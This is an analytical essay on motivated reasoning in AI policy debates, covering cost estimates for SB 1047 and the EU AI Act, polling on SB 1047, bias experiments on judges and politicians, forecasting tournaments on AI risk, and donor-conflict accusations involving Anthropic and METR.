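The benefit of a safety rule depends on how likely the harm is without the rule, how bad it would be, and what share of it the rule would prevent. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year. If the harm would cost $500 million, SB 1047's damage threshold, the rule has to cut the yearly chance of that harm by 10 percentage points to pay for itself. If the harm would cost $100 billion, a cut of 0.05 points is enough, but nobody can measure a difference that small in the chance of something that has never happened.

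An advocate can overstate a rule's benefit by counting the whole risk from AI as though the rule would remove it. California's SB 1047, for example, would not have covered developers with no business in the state or dangerous models that were cheap to train, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. A critic can understate the benefit by treating a risk that nobody can measure as zero, or by taking the absence of a disaster so far as strong evidence that none is coming. That absence is some evidence, but it is weak if the danger lies in systems that do not exist yet.

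Safety advocates and their critics accuse each other of bias. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accuse advocates of inflating threats to frighten the public and lawmakers in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report for a think tank that favors fewer restrictions on technology. The warning signs they list include apocalyptic language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and a habit of ignoring the downsides of those controls. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many people raise concerns about AI calmly.

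The complaint that advocates understate a rule's downsides is sometimes justified. The sponsor's description of SB 1047, for example, gave no sense that the bill required much of anyone. But the report builds its case on some of the most extreme voices, such as Yudkowsky, who called for being willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, while SB 1047 required safety plans and audits. Readers who see only the most extreme people on the other side will probably underrate the moderate ones, and this applies equally to advocates who quote only the most extreme libertarian manifestos. Critics who use the word "technopanic" are also explaining a belief before anyone has checked whether it is true.

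The tools for estimating harm leave plenty of room for people's wishes to affect their estimates. As Arnold and Toner wrote in 2024, tests of AI systems' risks and abilities were unstandardized and easy to manipulate, and marketing teams could pick out a few impressive results. Developers nearly always ran the detailed risk assessments themselves. Such tests have probably improved since then, but a test of what a model can do still does not measure how likely someone is to use it to kill people.

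Neither camp seems to have published an estimate of how much harm SB 1047 would have prevented. Most of the dispute at this step therefore looks like a fair difference of judgment under deep uncertainty, made worse by each side's choice of examples. Some people may also argue about something other than their main reason for supporting or opposing a rule. A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible will oppose almost any rule meant to prevent one, but may find it easier to argue about red tape, so answering that argument will not change her mind.

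### Estimating the cost

Two estimates of the cost of the European Union's AI Act started from the same figures but differed by a factor of thirteen, even though costs seem easier to estimate than disasters that have not happened. The Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that decides who gets into a school or gets a job.

The European Commission paid for a cost estimate to support its proposal. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, began with an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, estimated how long each would take, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. They then scaled this up in three steps:

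1. They divided forecasts of EU spending on AI by €170,000 to get a number of systems, and multiplied that by €29,277.
2. They subtracted the work that companies would have done anyway, such as checking that a system is accurate. By 2025 this reduced the cost by about 36%.
3. They assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and so took a tenth of the result.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021), Mueller wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which is skeptical of strict technology rules. In the report's introduction, the Center said it had used the European Commission's impact assessment "and further analyses".

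The team behind the original study replied two months later in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), named after the Brussels research institute that had led the work. They said that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and had ignored the work that companies already did. The study's own tables support them. Adding up its annual figures for 2021 to 2025 gives the following totals for the EU:

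| Assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| All AI regulated, companies already do none of the work, high forecast of AI spending | €31.3 billion |
| The same, but companies already do some of the work | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of AI regulated, companies already do some of the work, high forecast | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the low forecast | €1.0 billion |

The first row matches the Center's figure almost exactly, but it is inconsistent with the Center's own report, which put about 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors. Applying that share would have reduced the €31.3 billion to about €11 billion. CEPS considers even 35% too large, because the Act singles out particular uses within a sector, such as grading students, and not the whole of education.

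Mueller defended his figure by saying that it accounted for the cost of a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system, a set of internal procedures that can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. But the first row of the table covers only the five requirements, not quality management systems, so this defense fails if his figure came from there, as the match suggests. He made a stronger point when he said that the debate depended on how much AI would count as high-risk, since the 10% was an assumption.

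The Commission's staff also made choices that suited the Commission. They left quality management systems out of the official assessment because most companies making AI already had one, and said that including them would be "misleading". Yet Renda and colleagues had found that smaller firms were less likely to have one. They also found that a new system could cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, and that this expense might deter newcomers.

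The study's other assumptions also tend toward a low total. It priced labor at €32 an hour, which most experts at one of its own workshops thought too low for AI workers. They also thought testing might cost more than assumed, and the study left out legal and consulting fees. Doubling the hourly wage would raise the €2.4 billion to about €3.3 billion. Also assuming that 15% of AI is high-risk, the top of the Commission's range, would bring it to about €5 billion, twice the published estimate but less than a sixth of the Center's.

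Renda and colleagues stated these limits openly, and CEPS accepted that the true costs could be higher or lower. Their low estimate looks like a fair judgment that leaned toward their client's proposal. The Center's much larger error may have begun in haste, since DataGuidance's *EU* (2021), from a legal publisher with no obvious stake in the law, also reported the 17% as a share of total AI investment. But according to Tech Monitor, the Center stood by its estimate after the Commission called it flawed. Haste doesn't explain that, though either strategy or a real reluctance to give up a welcome number could. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, examined both the Commission's analysis and the Center's report critically, as an accurate assessor would.

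*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), a March 2026 article by the head of the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE, still uses the €31 billion figure in its headline but gives no source for it. The article estimates the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. An editor may have written the headline. The article also puts a small company's initial costs at up to €600,000, citing a German industry study, but the items in its footnote that add up to this total include €300,000 of annual operating costs.

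Bonefeld-Dahl describes a kind of cost that the 2021 calculations miss. Animals kept stopping production at a factory at night by setting off the safety barriers, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. The manufacturer abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. One anonymous story from an industry group is weak evidence, but abandoned projects never appear in a compliance budget, and someone who wants strict rules could easily forget to count them.

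Measured costs would be better than any of these estimates, but none exist yet for high-risk systems, so both sides still rely on forecasts. In July 2026 *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Setting the standard of proof

How sure a government should be before it acts depends partly on which mistake is worse, a needless rule or a preventable disaster. That is a value judgment, so someone who asks for a lot of proof, or only a little, is not necessarily biased. A desire to reach a particular conclusion is a better explanation when a person asks for stronger proof of claims she dislikes than of claims she likes.

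Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize such demands in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study, and that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and list fifteen ways to do it, including registering models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

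The history is less conclusive than it sounds because it draws on cases in which the danger turned out to be real. In 1977, by contrast, the US Congress required a health warning on the sweetener saccharin after it caused cancer in rats, then removed the requirement in 2000 after scientists concluded that the finding did not apply to people. An accurate assessor would want to know how often early warnings turn out to be right, which the examples of tobacco and saccharin cannot show.

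In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding rather than hype should guide policy. They do not ask governments to wait for more evidence, and they want policy to help produce it faster through testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers.

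The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend that governments make companies disclose more. An advocate who cites Bommasani and colleagues as defenders of delay, or a critic who cites them as opponents of regulation, has not read them carefully. The two groups still disagree about what to do in the meantime. Casper and colleagues worry more that demands for proof will be an excuse for doing nothing, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that fear will produce bad rules. This looks like a fair difference of judgment. Three of the *Science* paper's authors had led the group that advised Newsom after the veto, and SB 53, which emphasizes disclosure, resembles what both papers recommend.

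Lobbying over SB 1047 offers an example of a standard of evidence applied inconsistently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill "premature", then in the next paragraph relied on a consulting firm's forecast of generative AI's contribution to the economy. Both the harms the bill was meant to prevent and the economic gains lay in the future, but the Chamber accepted a forecast only for the gains.

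The American Prospect article had the opposite slant. It countered the prediction that companies would leave California by citing a few anonymous researchers who scorned the idea. It then reported without challenge that the heads of the leading companies thought human-level AI might arrive within five years and lead to extinction. The researchers may well have been right that companies would stay, but anonymous opinion is weak evidence, and a reader who hoped the bill would fail would have noticed that at once.

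These are cases of selective scrutiny, the habit that Lord and his colleagues looked for in the students they studied. They do not prove motivated reasoning, since a person who already thinks a claim likely can reasonably ask for less proof of it. As a simple check, an assessor can write down what would make her believe a forecast before she reads it, then apply the same test to a forecast from the other side.

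### Gauging public support

Polls on SB 1047 found that anywhere from 28% to 77% of Californians supported it.

| Who commissioned or promoted the poll | When (2024) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | May | 77% | |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Early August | 65% | |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
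| AIPI | Later in August | 70% | |
| AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

Most people knew little about SB 1047, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it. An accurate assessor would read the question before the result. The Chamber's poll asked about the bill straight after a question that prepared people to dislike it, which told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state has about 18 million jobs. The pollster then mentioned startups, fines, bureaucrats and companies that might move away, but gave no argument in the bill's favor. Wiener called the SB 1047 question a "push poll" question about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber answered that the wording came directly from the bill.

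AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave voters both sides. It described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused a catastrophe and they had not taken proper precautions. It then presented supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' view that the supporters were "fear mongering" and that the bill would create needless red tape and push companies out of the state.

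That question was much fairer, but it was not neutral. It implied that companies would face consequences only after a disaster, when the most disputed provision let the Attorney General act earlier. AIPI knew about that provision. In August it polled voters on changes proposed by Anthropic, then announced that voters rejected removing "pre-harm liability". It also called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that technology companies had not changed. Voters who have just heard of a bill can't give a mandate on its detailed amendments. Similarly, AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* described 59% as an "overwhelming majority".

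After criticism of its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. The question, published in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, mentioned the audits, the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. It included the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about weapons and cyberattacks. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

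If AIPI's earlier wording had created the support, a question that a critic helped write should have found much less of it. Instead, the joint poll found slightly more than the July poll. The Chamber's result is therefore the outlier, and its wording is the obvious reason. However, AIPI ran the joint poll, and the question ended with the supporters' argument, which may have raised support a little.

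Support also shrank as voters heard more. When they read fuller arguments from both camps, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they also learned which politicians, newspapers and technology figures were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Supporters still led, but a bill that leads in a poll may lose that lead during a campaign against it.

The two sides also got opposite answers about who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% preferred the federal government and 25% the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate. Both results can be accurate, because many people would prefer a national law but settle for a state one. An advocate who quotes only the joint poll, or a critic who quotes only the Chamber's, therefore misleads readers.

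The Chamber's question looks like strategy, since nobody trying to learn what voters thought would have written it that way. AIPI's questions were mostly fair, but it exaggerated the results when it announced them, which looks like a more ordinary kind of strategy. Motivated reasoning is more likely among the people who read the polls afterward. A legislator who wanted to vote no could find the Chamber's poll in a Politico newsletter, which at first left out the question's wording, and one who wanted to vote yes could choose from several AIPI polls.

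## Whether experts and policymakers are less biased, and whether both sides are equally so

Nearly all the experiments described so far used students and members of the public, but specialists and politicians do most of the arguing over AI rules. Specialists might be less biased because they know what to look for in evidence, or more biased because they have reputations to defend. Researchers have tested a few professional groups, though none that works on AI, and the groups behaved very differently.

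### Judges, lawyers and two invented cases

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. One concerned people accused of breaking a law against leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve by leaving reusable water containers in the desert. Some participants read that the accused were helping immigrants, and others that they were construction workers building a fence to keep immigrants out. The other problem concerned a police officer who had passed confidential information to a family planning center. Depending on the version, the center either gave out free information on birth control and abortion services or counseled women on alternatives to abortion. Participants had to decide whether the officer was guilty even if he had not known that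 the leak was illegal.

Both laws were ambiguous, so two unbiased people could reach different verdicts. But whom the accused had been helping was legally irrelevant, so it should not have affected anyone's verdict, yet it did affect the public's. In the desert case, 77% of hierarchical individualists found that the immigrants' helpers had broken the law, and 41% found that the construction workers had. Egalitarian communitarians leaned the other way, with 52% and 74%.

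The researchers then estimated, across both problems, how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values:

| Group | Effect of values on the verdict (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

Judges and lawyers mostly agreed with each other, whatever their values and whoever the accused had helped. The judges' verdicts were 20 times more likely with no bias than with a bias of 10 points, but only about 3 times more likely than with a bias of 5 points. The lawyers' verdicts were equally likely with no bias and with a 5-point bias. The experiment therefore makes a large bias among judges very unlikely, but it could have missed a bias of about 5 points, the low end of the 5-to-10-point range that better-controlled experiments on the public tend to find.

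The same judges and lawyers were as divided by their values as the public over the risks of global warming and of legalizing marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training protects people from this bias only while they are doing legal work. On their account, lawyers learn from experience which features of a case matter, and this keeps their attention off the others. The law students, partway through that training, fell between the lawyers and the public, but their result is too imprecise to conclude much from.

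The researchers thought that climate scientists and other risk experts probably have similar protection within their own fields, but that only a study of those experts could settle it. They also argued that experiments on the public provide no evidence about experts working in their own field, which seems too strong. Experts have friends and reputations too, so the results for the public are at least a reason to check.

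### Danish councillors

Politicians did much worse than judges. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 954 of Denmark's 2,445 city councillors, who regularly decide whether public bodies or private companies should provide local services. The survey first asked councillors whether they preferred public or private provision, then showed them a table of invented results, much like the one in the skin cream experiment. For example, 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were not, while 47 were satisfied with the other and 9 were not. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%.

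When the table named the schools only "A" and "B", about three-quarters of the councillors chose the right one. When the labels were "public school" and "private school", or when a similar table dealt with road maintenance, between 84% and 98% of councillors were right if the answer fully suited their views, but only 38% to 61% if it fully contradicted them. The team later gave the same problems to 1,006 Danish citizens and found a bias of about the same size.

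The researchers expected that enough evidence would overcome councillors' prior views. In another experiment, some councillors saw one row of figures about medical rehabilitation, and others saw three or five rows that all pointed the same way. Adding rows did not reduce the influence of prior views, and when the private provider had done better, five rows increased it. Extra rows made no significant difference when the public provider had done better, so the idea that more evidence makes politicians more biased is less well supported than the basic finding. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, team members Dahlmann and Petersen still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually, because few can stay credible while denying clear evidence for years.

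Some of the bias may have come from experience. Baekgaard's team asked which school was "best performing" according to the table, and a councillor who had spent years overseeing good public schools might have found it hard to set that knowledge aside. As in the German experiments on AI, the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so they could not fully separate what councillors wanted from what they already believed.

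Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested whether making people justify their judgments reduces bias. They gave 889 councillors and 2,109 citizens a similar table about elder care, and told some of them that they would have to explain their answer. This made citizens rely less on their political attitudes, but councillors relied on theirs more. In a separate experiment, both groups put more effort into the information when they had to justify their conclusions, so the councillors' extra effort seems to have gone into defending what they already thought.

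Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians are penalized for seeming inconsistent, while ordinary citizens are not. They cite earlier research in which having to justify an opinion made people's thinking less complex if they had already committed to a position. But they also cite more hopeful research in which discussion with colleagues reduced bias among policy experts at international organizations. In another study they cite, American state legislators were less likely to receive bad ratings from fact-checkers after a letter warned them about damage to their reputations.

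The two Danish papers are not independent evidence that politicians are biased, because the councillors' answers seem to come from the same survey in late 2014. Few of these councillors were full-time politicians, and members of a national parliament might behave differently.

### Which of them AI specialists resemble

AI policy specialists probably resemble judges in some of their work and councillors in the rest. A lawyer working out whether a bill covers fine-tuned models is doing the kind of task on which the lawyers in Kahan's experiment resisted bias. A statistician checking a table in a safety report is doing a roughly similar task. Neither comparison is exact, because the lawyers in the experiment had no client and some people who analyze AI bills do.

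Judges have thousands of past cases, an accepted method and higher courts that correct their mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience to use in estimating the chance that an AI system will escape human control. A specialist who gives a probability may be in much the same position as a judge giving an opinion on global warming: trained, but not in a way that applies directly to the question.

Many advocates and critics also share the councillors' main handicap, which is that they have taken a public position and have readers, donors or employers who would notice if they changed it. If they respond as the councillors did, asking them to explain their reasoning in public could produce better defenses of what they already think. Civil servants and staff at testing agencies, who have usually not published opinions on the rules they apply, may be more like the judges. These are only analogies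 until someone tests the specialists themselves.

### What the experts say they disagree about

Researchers have at least studied how prominent people in the AI debate argue. Lex Fridman, an American podcast host, interviews scientists, executives and writers at length, often about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. For the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence, they proceeded as follows:

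1. Two language models separately summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and a third combined the summaries.
2. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and the premises behind it. They labeled each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. If an argument did not make sense without an unstated premise, they added it.
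3. They paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and kept the 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other. The two speakers did not need to have met.
4. For each pair, they listed the points of conflict and identified the root disagreements. A conflict was not a root if it would disappear once the speakers had settled another one.

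| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The last column shows what would be expected if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise. They disagreed much more than that about forecasts and causes, and much less about facts and values.

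The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are typical of experts who disagree about AI risk. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent system. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one, and whether people's history of inventing defenses against new technologies applies to a disaster from which nobody recovers.

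Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check did not cover how the models sorted disagreements, which depends more on the models' judgment.

Koçak and colleagues say they analyzed only what people expressed, which "need not coincide with the private reasoning" behind an opinion, and they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. This limit matters for studying motivated reasoning because, as Kunda argued, people want their conclusions to look reasonable to an outsider. A guest who opposes AI rules because he dislikes government is unlikely to say so when Fridman asks whether AI could kill everyone. He is more likely to say that the danger is remote, which the models would record as a forecast.

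The researchers reply that their models added the premises that speakers left unstated, including more than two-fifths of the value judgments in their data. They also point to a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, which similarly concluded that the dispute was mostly about causes and forecasts. But the models could add only premises an argument needed to make sense. A forecast makes sense whether or not the speaker hopes it is true, so the models would not have added a wish behind it.

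Motivated reasoning could also affect disputes about causes and forecasts, which are questions of fact. If two-thirds of the root disagreements are of this kind, they leave plenty of room for both bias and honest differences in belief.

The finding also concerns how dangerous AI is, not what governments should do about it. Values may matter more when people judge a rule. When the researchers compared the views of Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, both men expected AI to eliminate some jobs, and two of their four root disagreements were about values. One was whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent government action. In the jobs debate as a whole, though, only about 7% of root disagreements were about values.

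In the study, optimists and pessimists discussing the same topic used a similar mix of premises, with neither side relying much more than the other on forecasts or values. This suggests that the two sides argue in similar ways, but the comparison did not measure how biased either side is.

### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Nobody has measured whether safety advocates or their critics are more biased, but psychologists have debated a similar question about American liberals and conservatives for decades. Some hold that conservatives think more rigidly, while others reply that everybody defends their group's beliefs.

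*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 American participants. It included only experiments in which people judged matched information that either supported or challenged their politics, such as the two death penalty studies or Cohen's welfare proposals. Bias was measured on a scale from 0, meaning people judged both kinds of information alike, to 1, the largest possible effect. Liberals scored 0.235 and conservatives 0.255, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

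The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in *False Equivalence* (2019) that researchers had chosen the topics and materials in these experiments for other purposes, often in ways that made a difference between liberals and conservatives less likely to appear. They also argued that rating welcome information more highly is not necessarily an error, and that nobody can say who is more biased without a standard for the correct answer. This second objection applies to much of the research on motivated reasoning, as the disputes over prior beliefs showed. Ditto's team had acknowledged that prior beliefs are hard to rule out, and tried to limit the problem by requiring closely matched information.

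Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together supporters of different theories to design a test. Some expected conservatives to be more rigid, others expected no difference, and others expected the extremes on both sides to be more rigid than the center. Of the 44 existing measures of rigidity they listed, they all accepted only one, which was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. To prevent anyone from favoring their own theory, a colleague who had not published in support of any of the theories analyzed the data.

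The researchers wrote pairs of claims that favored opposite sides. In one pair, the claims were that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They first tested the claims on about 2,000 people to find pairs and sources that would be fair to both sides. In the main studies, 6,181 Americans rated how accurate a claim was from 0 to 100, read evidence for it attributed to a university or another source, and rated it again. Each person saw only one claim from each pair.

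Most people moved toward the evidence. Liberals moved by 20.4 points on average in the first study and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, which included extra people from both extremes, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. When the researchers combined the studies, people one standard deviation more conservative than average (a fairly typical distance from the middle of the group) moved about 1 point less, and people one standard deviation more politically extreme moved between 1 and 1.5 points less. Conservatism made a significant difference only when measured by what people called themselves, not by their views on particular issues.

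The team agreed on these numbers but not on what they mean. Moderates were the least rigid, and if any group was especially rigid, it was the far right. But the differences were so small that someone who thinks both sides are equally biased could also cite the result as support. The researchers concluded that asking when people are rigid would be more useful than asking which side is.

Another difference is that Bowes and colleagues tested how stubborn people are, while Ditto and colleagues tested whether people favor their own side. A person who accepted all the evidence that favored her side and ignored the rest could get the same average score from Bowes's team as a person who moved halfway toward the evidence every time, though only the first is highly partisan. Neither team found a large difference between left and right.

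### Why this does not settle the matter for AI

Even a large difference in bias between left and right would be weak evidence about which AI camp is more biased, because both parties contain supporters and opponents of AI rules. The AI debate also doesn't divide neatly into two sides. Koçak and colleagues describe three groups: "boomers", who expect great benefits; the doomers; and a group that favors "responsible development". Members of the third group, like the ethicists, can doubt talk of extinction and still want rules.

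Libertarian critics of regulation are also hard to place because they tend to be conservative about the economy and liberal about social questions. Bowes and colleagues found the link between conservatism and rigidity more reliable for social questions than for economic ones. They suggested, only as an idea for future research, that moderate libertarians might be the least rigid people. But an AI policy expert who publishes a manifesto against regulation may not count as moderate.

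Two groups can be equally biased on average across many topics and still differ on particular ones. Ditto and colleagues explain that people defend the beliefs that matter most to them, so liberals might be more biased on one topic and conservatives on another, and the differences could cancel out. If the AI camps follow the same pattern, advocates might be harsher than critics on a study that found a dangerous-looking model safe, and critics might be harsher on a study that found a costly rule worthwhile. Which camp is more biased would then depend on the kind of evidence.

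### Who underestimated AI progress

Another way to compare groups is to check their forecasts against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive written arguments.

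According to Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, the typical superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the typical AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, as it announced in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

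| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. An advocate could fairly cite this against anyone who relies on the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. But it does not show that wishful thinking caused the error, because superforecasters often assume that things will go on much as before, which would produce the same mistake.

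The experts' advantage did not extend to green technology. Both groups expected it to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

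Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. People who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest, so the record so far does not show whose long-term estimates to trust.

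The organizers also scored predictions about the distant future by rewarding people for guessing what the other participants would say. The highest scorers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. That favors the skeptics, but nobody knows whether people who are good at guessing others' opinions are also good at predicting 2100. Superforecasters also had an advantage in this guessing, since many of them know each other and had discussed forecasts before.

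If the superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, correcting that would close only part of their gap with the AI experts. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, and the AI experts had put it at 2%. When the organizers asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human labor had arrived by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, although both groups were now assuming the same AI. The rest of the disagreement must come from what they thought such an AI would do or how they thought people would respond to it.

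The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks to humanity.

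## Accusing the other side of bias

People in both AI camps often talk as if they know the other is more biased. Advocates point to critics' investments, and critics point to advocates' careers and donors. These accusations rest on facts about the camps themselves, but psychologists have studied why people make such accusations, and what happens afterward, among students and other members of the public.

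### The case against advocates

The simplest accusation is about careers. Someone who has warned for ten years that AI may kill everyone probably owes her job, many of her friends and her audience to that warning, and she could lose all three if the danger turned out to be small. Some advocates admit on their own forums that loyalty to friends and a desire to be proved right could make them too pessimistic. They add that many of them love technology and would be delighted to learn that AI was safe, which could bias them the other way.

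Another accusation is about donors, because a few rich people pay for much of the work on AI risk and some of them also own part of Anthropic. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, makes this case most fully in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He names two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund the AI safety movement. Erickson thinks this helps explain the events of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He says the first three accounts to spread the announcement belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

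The shared donor is weaker evidence of a planned campaign than it may seem. When a few people fund most of a small field, those who spread its news fastest will often have a donor in common, whether or not anyone planned it. Tallinn was also worried before he had a stake in Anthropic, since he helped found a research center on existential risk in 2012, years before the company existed. Erickson says that he had Anthropic's own model, Claude, write nearly all of the column, and that Claude concluded the facts looked like a well-orchestrated campaign. But a chatbot asked to connect suspicious facts will usually connect them, so its conclusion is not an admission from inside the company.

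Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes the donor charge against organizations that test AI models. He traced the ties among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities help create the evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent jobs at the company under test, past consulting for it and pending job offers from it, and that they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

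Critics mention METR more than any other evaluator. It is a nonprofit that has begun working inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It also received $10 million through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

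METR is open about most of this. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has not taken payment from frontier companies for evaluations and has to compete with them for staff. METR's employees could presumably earn more at the firms they examine, which counts against the idea that money motivates them, but they still face the problem of judging their friends.

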